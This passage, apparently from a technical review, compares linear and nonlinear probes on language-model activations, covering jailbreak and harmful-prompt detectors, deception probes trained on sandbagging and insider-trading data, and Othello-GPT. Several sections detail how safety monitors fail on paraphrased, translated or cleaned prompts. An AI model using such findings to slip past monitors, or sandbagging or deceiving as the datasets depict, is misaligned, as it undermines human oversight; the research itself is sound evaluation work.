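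Voronkova and colleagues conclude that the performance comes from the features rather than a specific classifier. Their baselines support this. When they kept XGBoost but replaced the topological features with the same number of eigenvalue features from the attention maps, the average AUROC fell by 0.029 on both benchmarks, about seven times the average gap between XGBoost and logistic regression.

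XGBoost still has a practical advantage because it matched tuned classifiers without tuning and trained in about 30 seconds per fold. But the comparison covers only training and testing on the same benchmark. When Voronkova and colleagues trained XGBoost on one benchmark and tested it on the other, its average AUROC fell to about 0.70 on MBPP and 0.68 on HumanEval. They didn't report how the other three classifiers transferred.

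### Fifteen features of internal disagreement

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) uses far fewer features to detect a model's wrong true-or-false judgments. At the last few tokens of the prompt, the method converts the activation in each layer except the last into probabilities for "True" and "False", as if the model had to answer at that point. It turns each pair of probabilities into a score between −1 and 1. Fixed rules then adjust the scores by passing them from token to token and layer to layer.

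They divide the layers into lower, middle and upper thirds and record five numbers for each: the mean and variance of the scores before and after the adjustment, and the number of linked scores that disagree. They then train XGBoost, with 100 trees of depth 2, on the resulting 15 features, using 250 claims per dataset.

The average AUROC over six datasets was 0.82, the same as for an MLP on last-layer activations. The baselines also included each kind of feature by itself and methods that sample several answers, but no linear model on the 15 features, so it is unclear whether trees improved the result. The variance of the unadjusted scores alone reached an AUROC of 0.77, so a simple classifier might have come close to 0.82.

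Chen and colleagues also used trees to explain the errors. They applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it, and found that disagreement in the middle layers contributed most. Other researchers choose linear models for similar inputs. For example, *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) applies logistic regression to a few standardised summaries of attention and output entropy.

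### Why summary features can suit trees

Each summary feature measures something specific, so a single split can be informative. Trees are also unaffected by differences in scale between features, such as a count of disagreements that can run into the dozens and a variance that stays below 1. With 15 features and 250 training claims, there are few irrelevant features that a tree could fit by chance.

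Some effects may also have thresholds. Suppose a mean score near 1 or −1 indicates a confident judgment, and most errors occur between −0.2 and 0.2. A tree can isolate that range with two splits. Logistic regression can't do this unless the researcher adds the score's absolute value as another column, because its prediction otherwise only rises or only falls as the score increases.

Residual-stream coordinates lack these advantages. There are thousands of them, each may have no meaning on its own, and a rotation that leaves the model's output unchanged can change a random forest's accuracy.

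The results only partly fit this explanation. Logistic regression and the SVM matched XGBoost on CodeTD's features, even though those features have individual meanings. Trees also led by a wide margin in two of the studies on text embeddings, whose coordinates have no obvious individual meanings. Weak linear baselines, near-duplicates and source confounds may explain those leads, but embeddings could also contain a nonlinear signal, for example if different kinds of attack form separate clusters. If a tuned RBF SVM also beat a tuned logistic regression on unscaled embeddings, the choice of coordinates could not explain the gap.

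### What summaries reveal about activations

When tree ensembles do better on text embeddings or attention summaries, that doesn't show whether the property is linearly available in the monitored model's activations. Text embeddings come from a different model, and attention summaries are calculated nonlinearly from the monitored model. Logistic regression on CodeTD's features is therefore a nonlinear function of the activations, so its tie with XGBoost doesn't show that code correctness is linearly available.

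Trees can outperform linear probes on summaries of an activation even when the label is linear in the activation itself. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is a. A linear probe on the activation is always right. If a researcher keeps only two summaries, b and the product ab, any weighted sum of them has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, but a tree of depth 2 can recover the label perfectly because b × ab = a.

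Summaries can also make a label easier for a linear model to predict. If the label is ab, a linear probe on the activation performs at chance, while logistic regression on the summaries is perfect because the researcher already multiplied a and b when computing them.

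## Harmful prompts: classifiers that agree and fail together

Probes that detect harmful prompts often reach accuracies near 99% whichever classifier a researcher picks. Several classifiers can agree because they all learned the same quirk of the training data, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the activations encode harm.

In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) compared a random forest, an RBF SVM, a linear SVM and logistic regression at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They did not include boosted trees. The features were compressed internals of GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and Mamba-2, a 64-layer model that updates a running state token by token instead of using attention.

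### Compressing a stack of prompts

At one layer, each prompt produces a table of numbers with a row per token and a column per coordinate. Kadali and Papalexakis stacked the tables of all prompts into a three-way array X and applied a CP decomposition, which approximates each entry by a sum of R products:

X[t, j, k] ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ[t] · bᵣ[j] · cᵣ[k]

Here t is the token position, j the coordinate and k the prompt. Each component r has one pattern over positions, aᵣ, and one over coordinates, bᵣ. The number cᵣ[k] is the strength of component r in prompt k, so each prompt is reduced to R numbers, which the classifier takes as input. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, used R = 20.

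If we hold the patterns fixed, the best-fitting strengths are weighted sums of the prompt's activations. A linear classifier on the strengths is then also linear in the activations, but it can use only about 20 directions. If a forest beats it, the label may depend nonlinearly on the strengths, but a linear probe on the full activations might still do as well as the forest.

The method has two weaknesses. Kadali and Papalexakis decomposed all the prompts together before splitting them into folds, so the test prompts influenced the features, although their labels did not. Prompts of different lengths also need padding to fit into one array, so a component concentrated on late positions could reflect little more than prompt length.

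### Scores by layer

The prompts came from a public jailbreak dataset, 240 for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2. Kadali and Papalexakis report F1 scores from five-fold cross-validation. F1 normally combines precision and recall, but nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/240 or 1/400, so they are probably plain accuracies. (With two classes, one common way of averaging F1 gives exactly the accuracy.)

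For GPT-J, each cell gives the score in percent on the attention output, then on the output of the whole layer:

| Layer | Random forest | RBF SVM | Linear SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.5 / 67.5 | 76.6 / 68.7 | 77.1 / 52.9 | 76.6 / 52.9 |
| 5 | 80.4 / 70.0 | 77.1 / 70.1 | 77.1 / 53.7 | 77.1 / 53.7 |
| 15 | 90.0 / 69.6 | 77.5 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 75.8 |
| 16 | 92.5 / 70.0 | 77.1 / 71.7 | 77.1 / 75.8 | 77.1 / 75.4 |
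| 26 | 94.5 / 79.2 | 77.1 / 71.2 | 77.1 / 75.4 | 77.1 / 75.4 |
| 27 | 90.1 / 90.4 | 76.2 / 92.1 | 77.1 / 93.3 | 76.2 / 91.7 |

For Mamba-2, the first score is for the mixer, which plays the role of attention, and the second is for the whole block:

| Layer | Random forest | RBF SVM | Linear SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.5 / 75.5 | 76.5 / 76.5 | 76.5 / 76.5 | 76.0 / 77.2 |
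| 7 | 79.0 / 77.0 | 78.0 / 76.7 | 77.5 / 77.0 | 78.7 / 77.0 |
| 31 | 93.0 / 86.0 | 90.5 / 77.5 | 92.5 / 83.0 | 92.5 / 81.7 |
| 32 | 93.5 / 83.5 | 94.2 / 76.7 | 92.7 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 80.2 |
| 62 | 80.2 / 86.7 | 78.0 / 89.0 | 77.5 / 88.2 | 77.7 / 88.0 |
| 63 | 81.5 / 82.7 | 80.7 / 79.2 | 79.5 / 79.2 | 81.0 / 80.5 |

Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how much the scores varied between folds, but we can estimate it roughly from the fold sizes. A GPT-J fold has 48 test prompts, so the score of a classifier with a true accuracy of 77% would vary by about 6 points from fold to fold by chance. The average over all 240 prompts has a standard error of about 2.7 points. For Mamba-2, the standard error is about 1.3 points at an accuracy of 93%.

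Most of the gaps between classifiers on Mamba-2 are within this noise. On the mixer at layer 32, for example, the four classifiers differ by at most 6 prompts out of 400. The main exception is the block output at layers 31 and 32, where the RBF SVM scores 7 to 9 points lower than the random forest.

The forest's lead on GPT-J's attention outputs is too large to be noise. At layer 16, the forest classifies 222 prompts correctly and logistic regression classifies 185. That difference would be more than four standard errors even if the two classifiers' errors overlapped as little as possible.

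Either a nonlinear signal or a difference in feature scale could explain the forest's lead. Thirteen of the 18 attention scores for the other three classifiers are exactly 77.1%, which suggests that all three relied on one dominant feature. This could happen if one component had a much larger scale than the rest, since scale affects these three classifiers but not the forest. Kadali and Papalexakis don't mention standardising the features, which would be an easy way to test this explanation.

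The gaps between the classifiers also nearly disappear when each uses its best location, with top scores ranging from 91.7 to 94.5% on GPT-J and from 92.7 to 94.2% on Mamba-2. Choosing locations by test score inflates these scores a little, but it does so for every classifier.

The early layer outputs of GPT-J are better evidence of a nonlinear signal. At layers 4 and 5, the forest and the RBF SVM, which work in very different ways, both score about 15 points above the two linear classifiers. By layer 15 the linear classifiers have caught up, so the signal the nonlinear classifiers used seems to have become linearly readable, though it might still have been prompt length.

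### Harmless prompts that look harmful

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts to test what such classifiers learn. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, using the last layer's activation at the last token. Their main classifier was an SVM. On Google's Gemma-3-4b-it they also tried logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units, but no trees. All three were 99.0% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets.

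Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to recognise harm should classify these cleaned prompts as benign, but the three classifiers did so for only about 23 to 30% of them. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose again, to 82.7% for the SVM and 90.2% for the MLP.

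The SVM followed the same pattern on two other models and on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. These are its accuracies in percent when the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions:

| Model | Dataset | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
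| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

They also trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without activations. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, its accuracy was 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. The original task is therefore easy to solve from vocabulary alone, so 99% accuracy is weak evidence that the probes detect harm. The probes may still use different cues from the naive Bayes classifier, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

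Another test used harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of these as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harm. They call this problem "inherent to the probing paradigm" because the SVM, logistic regression and the MLP all failed.

### Why the agreement adds little

The three classifiers were trained on the same prompts. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so anything that distinguishes the two datasets also predicts the label. If harmful requests nearly always open with "How to" or "Write a" and ordinary instructions rarely do, any reasonable classifier will learn to use that phrasing.

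We therefore can't tell from three matching scores of 99% what the probes learned. A probe would score about 99% on this test whether it detected harm or phrasing, so the result doesn't favour either explanation, even when repeated with a second and third classifier.

The shared failure on cleaned prompts is evidence that the probes weren't detecting only harm, but it counts as roughly one result instead of three. If phrasing separates the training data well enough for an SVM to rely on it, logistic regression and an MLP will probably rely on it too. The failure could be due to the training data, and the experiment doesn't show that a probe trained on better data would also fail.

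Such artefacts are common. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, more than half of which contained only one class. Logistic regression on raw Llama-3.1-8B activations identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found that response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 for one model in a test with changed personas. In another of their tests, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the label. All four classifier families could exploit shortcuts like these.

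One experiment suggests that the training data is the cause. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and with similar phrasing. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did poorly on these pairs. Probes trained on the matched pairs could tell harmful requests from harmless ones on all three models Schwarz tried. The activations therefore did contain the distinction, but probes could fit the original training data without learning it.

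### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

The way Wang and colleagues measured the failure also has a problem. Every cleaned prompt is harmless, so accuracy on the cleaned set is the share of prompts that score below the probe's threshold. That share can fall sharply even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above cleaned ones.

Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0, and in the training data harmful prompts score around 5 and ordinary ones around −5. If the cleaned prompts score around 2, the probe flags all of them, so its accuracy on them is 0%. But it still scores every harmful prompt above every cleaned one, so the AUROC between the two groups is 1, and moving the threshold to 3.5 would separate them. If the cleaned prompts also score around 5, the accuracy is again 0%, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the two groups.

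The published accuracies leave both possibilities open. If the probe flags a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the cleaned ones, the AUROC between the two groups can lie anywhere in the range

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the SVM on Gemma and AdvBench, the true positive rate t is about 0.99 and the false positive rate f is 0.756, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues had the scores for both groups but reported only accuracies.

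The recovery after paraphrasing is ambiguous for the same reason. Any rewording that lowers the probe's scores will raise its accuracy on a set of harmless prompts. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show whether the probe still flags them. The MLP's 7.5-point lead over the SVM could likewise mean only that the MLP labels more of the paraphrased prompts benign, whatever their content.

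Another experiment by Wang and colleagues does suggest that the ranking suffered. They trained each SVM on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, then tested it on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. Seven models, two harmful training sets and two harmful test sets give 28 comparisons, and in 14 of them the SVM flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The SVM on Gemma-3-27b that had trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. This couldn't happen at any threshold if harmful prompts still ranked consistently above harmless ones. But these prompts came from entirely new datasets, so the result doesn't settle whether the ranking suffered on the cleaned ones.

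### AUROC on altered prompts

Schwarz's matched pairs are similar to the cleaned prompts, and Schwarz did report AUROCs. The main probe was linear, with its direction given by the difference between the two class means. Schwarz set its threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts from the training sources. On 70 pairs, across five models, it caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. Judged only by its accuracy on the harmless prompts, it did about as badly as Wang and colleagues' probes.

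The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests, but less well. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original task to between 0.701 and 0.860. When Schwarz kept the scores and chose a new threshold on other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23 to 33%. Before that, the average had been at least 49% for the Llama model, which had flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The new threshold therefore removed some of the added errors, and the rest were due to the weaker ranking.

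Schwarz also trained logistic regression, an RBF SVM and a small MLP on the same activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. These classifiers flagged fewer harmless requests than the main probe but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Their thresholds had become too strict and the main probe's too lenient, so the direction of the error can depend on the classifier.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found a similar partial loss with many more models. They tested 15 models on 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful ones with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with alarming words. L2 logistic regression and an MLP on activations at the end of the request both had a median AUROC of 0.809, down from at least 0.998 on ordinary test prompts.

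These probes did not rank prompts much better than text classifiers trained on the same 4,000 examples. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.75 on weighted word counts and 0.794 on sentence embeddings, and an MLP on sentence embeddings reached 0.811. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests with persuasive framing, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of logistic regression on embeddings. This advantage held for all 15 models, so the probe must have used something that the embedding classifier missed.

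The linear probe and the MLP had identical AUROCs but different detection rates. When Mishra and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, the linear probe caught a median of 31.5% of harmful prompts and the MLP 36.0%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) likewise treats AUROC and the detection rate at a chosen threshold as separate measures of a jailbreak detector.

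Fomin found both kinds of failure in a single benchmark by training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. The AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. On held-out datasets with both classes, it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so logistic regression ranked prompts well on some datasets and poorly on others. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73.

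An MLP was almost as accurate as logistic regression in this test, 80.1% against 81.8%, but had a lower AUROC of 0.841. The difference in AUROC is hard to interpret because each AUROC pools scores from separately trained classifiers, one for each left-out dataset. If the MLP's scores shift more between datasets, its pooled AUROC falls even if the ranking within each dataset is intact.

### When the ranking reverses

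Probes for deception can do no better than chance on a new dataset. In a 2026 test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, logistic regression was trained to separate honest from deceptive responses using the average activation over each response. The three datasets, released by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covered role-played dialogues, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A larger model had written all the responses. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, but it fell to 0.468 over 30 tests on a dataset not used for training.

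That average is slightly misleading because one pairing pulls it down. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, while the other 25 tests average about 0.52. An AUROC of 0.157 means the probe usually scores honest responses above deceptive ones, which moving the threshold cannot fix. Reversing the sign of the scores would raise these five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do this would require labeled examples from the new dataset.

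The reversal may be due to format, since the role-playing data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging dataset, probes scored at least 0.99 even on the smallest model, which also suggests an easy shortcut. The test included only logistic regression, so it can't show whether other classifiers would have reversed too.

### Classifiers that agree, then separate

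Classifiers that perform equally well on familiar data can get worse by different amounts on altered data. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and XGBoost as detectors of harmful prompts. The classifiers used attention weights as features, rather than activations. These weights measure how strongly each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, at the last position of the prompt, attends to a short learned sequence inserted near the start. All three classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.98 on the original data. On altered prompts, such as paraphrases and translations, the average AUROC was 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for the linear SVM and 0.75 for XGBoost.

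Thresholds transferred poorly here as well. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, XGBoost still had an AUROC of 0.850, but its F1 score fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold on some labeled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 to 0.664.

On prompts translated into Japanese, all three classifiers usually ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.01 to 0.08 for the two linear classifiers and 0.228 for XGBoost. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation, which made the prompts unusually similar to one another.

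XGBoost held up best, but that doesn't mean harm has a nonlinear form in these features, because Luo and colleagues used fixed settings for the classifiers instead of tuning them. The two linear classifiers also differ by 0.09 even though both have flat boundaries, and that gap is nearly as large as the 0.11 between the linear SVM and XGBoost.

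## What it means when a nonlinear probe wins

Even when neither poor tuning nor a confound explains why a nonlinear probe beats a linear one by a wide margin, the gap can come from how the property is labeled rather than from the model storing it nonlinearly. The best-known case where researchers inferred nonlinear storage from such a gap is Othello-GPT, the small Othello transformer mentioned earlier, and a change of labels later closed that gap.

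### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on its 512-number activations to classify each square as black, white or empty.

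The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, while an MLP probe's error rate fell as low as 1.7%. On a copy of the network with random weights, the MLP's error rate was at least 25.4%, so it could not simply compute the board from traces of the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation was not in a simple linear form.

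Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and relabeled the squares from the current player's point of view. At odd steps of the game, black discs became "mine" and white discs "yours", and at even steps the reverse. These are the accuracies at each probe's best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
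|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Not tested | 99.6% |

The linear probe did slightly better with the new labels than the MLP had with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels, rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

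The algebra is short. For one square, let s be 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, and let t be 1 at odd steps and −1 at even steps. The relative label, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", is

m = s × t

and because t² = 1, it follows that s = m × t. If the model stores m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can read either of them. But a disc's colour is their product, which on occupied squares is the exclusive-or pattern from the artificial dataset, where no weighted sum ranks better than chance.

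The scores fit this account. On average, about 53% of the squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73.5% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0% for the linear probe, which had apparently learned which squares were empty and very little about colour.

Two linear probes for black and white, one trained on odd steps and the other on even steps, should also close the gap. Within each set of steps t is constant, so a disc's colour and its owner are the same label, and the two probes should do about as well as the probe for "mine" and "yours".

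Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model used the directions they had found. To change a disc's owner, they added the matching direction to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 test positions. They averaged 0.12 with the earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step using the MLP probe's gradients, and 2.72 with no change to the activations.

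The MLP's original win was still real, because it recovered black and white, which are not linearly available in this model. But results from one set of labels don't justify a claim about how the model represents the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe could recover the squared distance exactly, but not the distance itself.

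The same thing could happen with probes for correctness. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and linearly stores both whether it will answer yes and whether yes is the true answer. Its answer is correct when the two agree, which is again a product. A linear probe for correctness would do badly and boosted trees might do well, even though the model stores both variables linearly. Training one linear probe on the cases where the model answers yes and another on the cases where it answers no would reveal this.

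Relabeling doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues list several features found in nonlinear shapes. One recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells, and a weighted sum can't measure distance from the centre. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still succeed on a nonlinear shape, depending on the label. A line can cut any single day off the circle, so a linear probe can pick out Tuesdays, but it would fail on a label that alternates around the circle.

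### Removing composition from models of molecules

Sometimes the researcher's own processing creates the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) probed models that predict the properties of molecules from the positions of their atoms. The same algebra applies to any table of activations, including a language model's.

Steier wanted to know what the activations held about a molecule's structure beyond its atomic composition. Six numbers described the composition of each of the 2,000 small molecules: the shares of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms, and the total number of atoms. Steier used least squares, fitted only on the training folds, to predict every activation coordinate from these numbers, then subtracted the predictions and trained probes on the residuals.

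As a check, Steier had the probes predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Steier scored them by R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. Ridge regression, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, had an R² of about −0.003 on all six models in the check. Boosted trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

Ridge regression had to fail because average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, and the residuals of a least-squares fit on those shares have zero correlation with every such sum. A linear probe therefore has nothing to fit on the training data, whatever the activations contain. But the subtraction leaves nonlinear functions of composition in place, and trees can use those.

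A small example shows how complete the recovery can be. Let z take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and let one activation coordinate depend on it as follows:

| z | Coordinate | Best straight-line prediction (2z) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The residual has zero correlation with z, so a linear probe on it always predicts the average of z. But each value of z gives a different residual, so a tree with splits at −2, 0 and 2 recovers z exactly.

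Suppose a second coordinate holds z itself. Before the subtraction, a linear probe could read z perfectly. Afterwards that coordinate is zero for every example, and only the tree recovers z. The tree's win on the residuals therefore doesn't mean that the model stored z only nonlinearly, because the subtraction removed the linear copy and left the nonlinear one.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends using only linear probes after such a removal. That is good advice for measuring what remains linearly accessible. But the trees' scores also correctly showed that the activations still contained information about composition. This matters when the goal of removing a confound is to stop a monitor from using it, since a nonlinear monitor could use whatever the subtraction left behind.

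Matching avoids the problem for every type of classifier. Steier also compared isomers, molecules with the same formula but different structures, so that composition could not help. A logistic regression on the difference between two isomers' activations correctly identified the one with the larger HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property, in 66.5 to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the model. The equivalent for prompts would be to compare only those of the same length.

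### Code correctness and prompt length

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied the same kind of subtraction to a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and got a very different result. The model attempted 444 programming tasks and solved 178 (40.1%) on the first try. The probe was trained to predict success from the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. It was an L2-regularized logistic regression on principal components, and cross-validation within the training data selected the penalty and one of the last eight layers.

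Prompt length was an obvious confound, so Di Cicco also removed its linear effect from every coordinate and trained the probe again. These are average AUROCs over 50 random splits:

| Input | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Logistic regression | 0.881 |
| Activations, prompt length removed | Logistic regression | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | Logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length only | MLP | 0.657 |
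| Prompt length only | Boosted trees | 0.649 |
| Prompt length only | Random forest | 0.642 |

The subtraction lowered the probe's score by 0.039, about a tenth of its lead over chance. As with the molecules, curved functions of length may have survived it. But the last three rows show that flexible classifiers predicting from length did no better than logistic regression, and all four scores are far below the probe's 0.842, so leftover traces of length can't explain most of its success. Steier's target was an exact function of the removed variables, so whatever survived was enough to predict it, whereas length only weakly predicts whether code works.

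Di Cicco trained the nonlinear classifiers in this study only on prompt length, not on activations, so boosted trees trained on activations might have beaten the linear probe's 0.881. Code correctness is linearly decodable here by an absolute standard, but nobody has compared linear and nonlinear probes on these data.

Task difficulty is a more serious confound than length. The tasks were a mix of easy, medium and hard, and a probe that recognised hard problems would predict failure well without detecting anything about the model's own solution. Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty. The sample is also small. With only 444 tasks, the AUROC of 0.881 has a standard error of about 0.02. The reported 95% interval of ±0.008 covers only the variation between splits of the same tasks.

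### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can also win by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much different probes can memorise. They probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, for the part of speech of each word in a set of newspaper sentences. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb.

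They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random labels. They also tested a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the random version, each distinct word always pointed to the same one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The linear-style probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it multiplies the coordinates of two words' activations in pairs and takes a weighted sum.

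| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so its lead is no reason to think that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. Its 3.3-point lead on the real dependency labels is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a nonlinear signal or the MLP's greater ability to memorise. Selectivity doesn't show which, because accuracy on random labels measures how much a probe can memorise, and the probe may memorise much less when the real labels follow a simpler rule.

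*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity conflicted with other evidence. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so a high score on these labels is partly due to the activations.

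Control tasks also need items that appear in both the training and test data, as words do, so that a probe can use the random labels it has memorised. If every prompt has its own random label, all probes score at chance on new prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solved this for activations taken from a model's written reasoning by using their position in the reasoning as the repeating item. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so the control probe could use only position. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's by 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

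A similar control could help explain XGBoost's lead on invented identifiers. A researcher could randomly mark some of the 889 identifiers as invented, relabel the responses to match, and retrain both probes. If XGBoost's lead were just as large on these random labels, its original lead probably came from memorising identifiers.

### The dispute over probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite: always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about a label T from knowing the activation R:

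I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the label, the lowest average log loss possible without the activation, and H(T | R) is the lowest possible with it. A probe's expected log loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. For parts of speech in English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and an MLP on activations from BERT, an early transformer, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

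Mutual information doesn't describe the form of the signal. If a probe is only meant to estimate it, there is no difference between a probe that reads linguistic structure and one that learns the task, and a win for XGBoost would only mean a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself, provided that different sentences give different activations. By the same reasoning, the activations of a network with random weights would usually contain just as much. Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers may care about how easy the information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

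Their own results show why ease of extraction matters. In Turkish, their probes had a loss of 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. But the probes had only about 38,000 words to learn from, and evidently extracted less information from BERT's activations.

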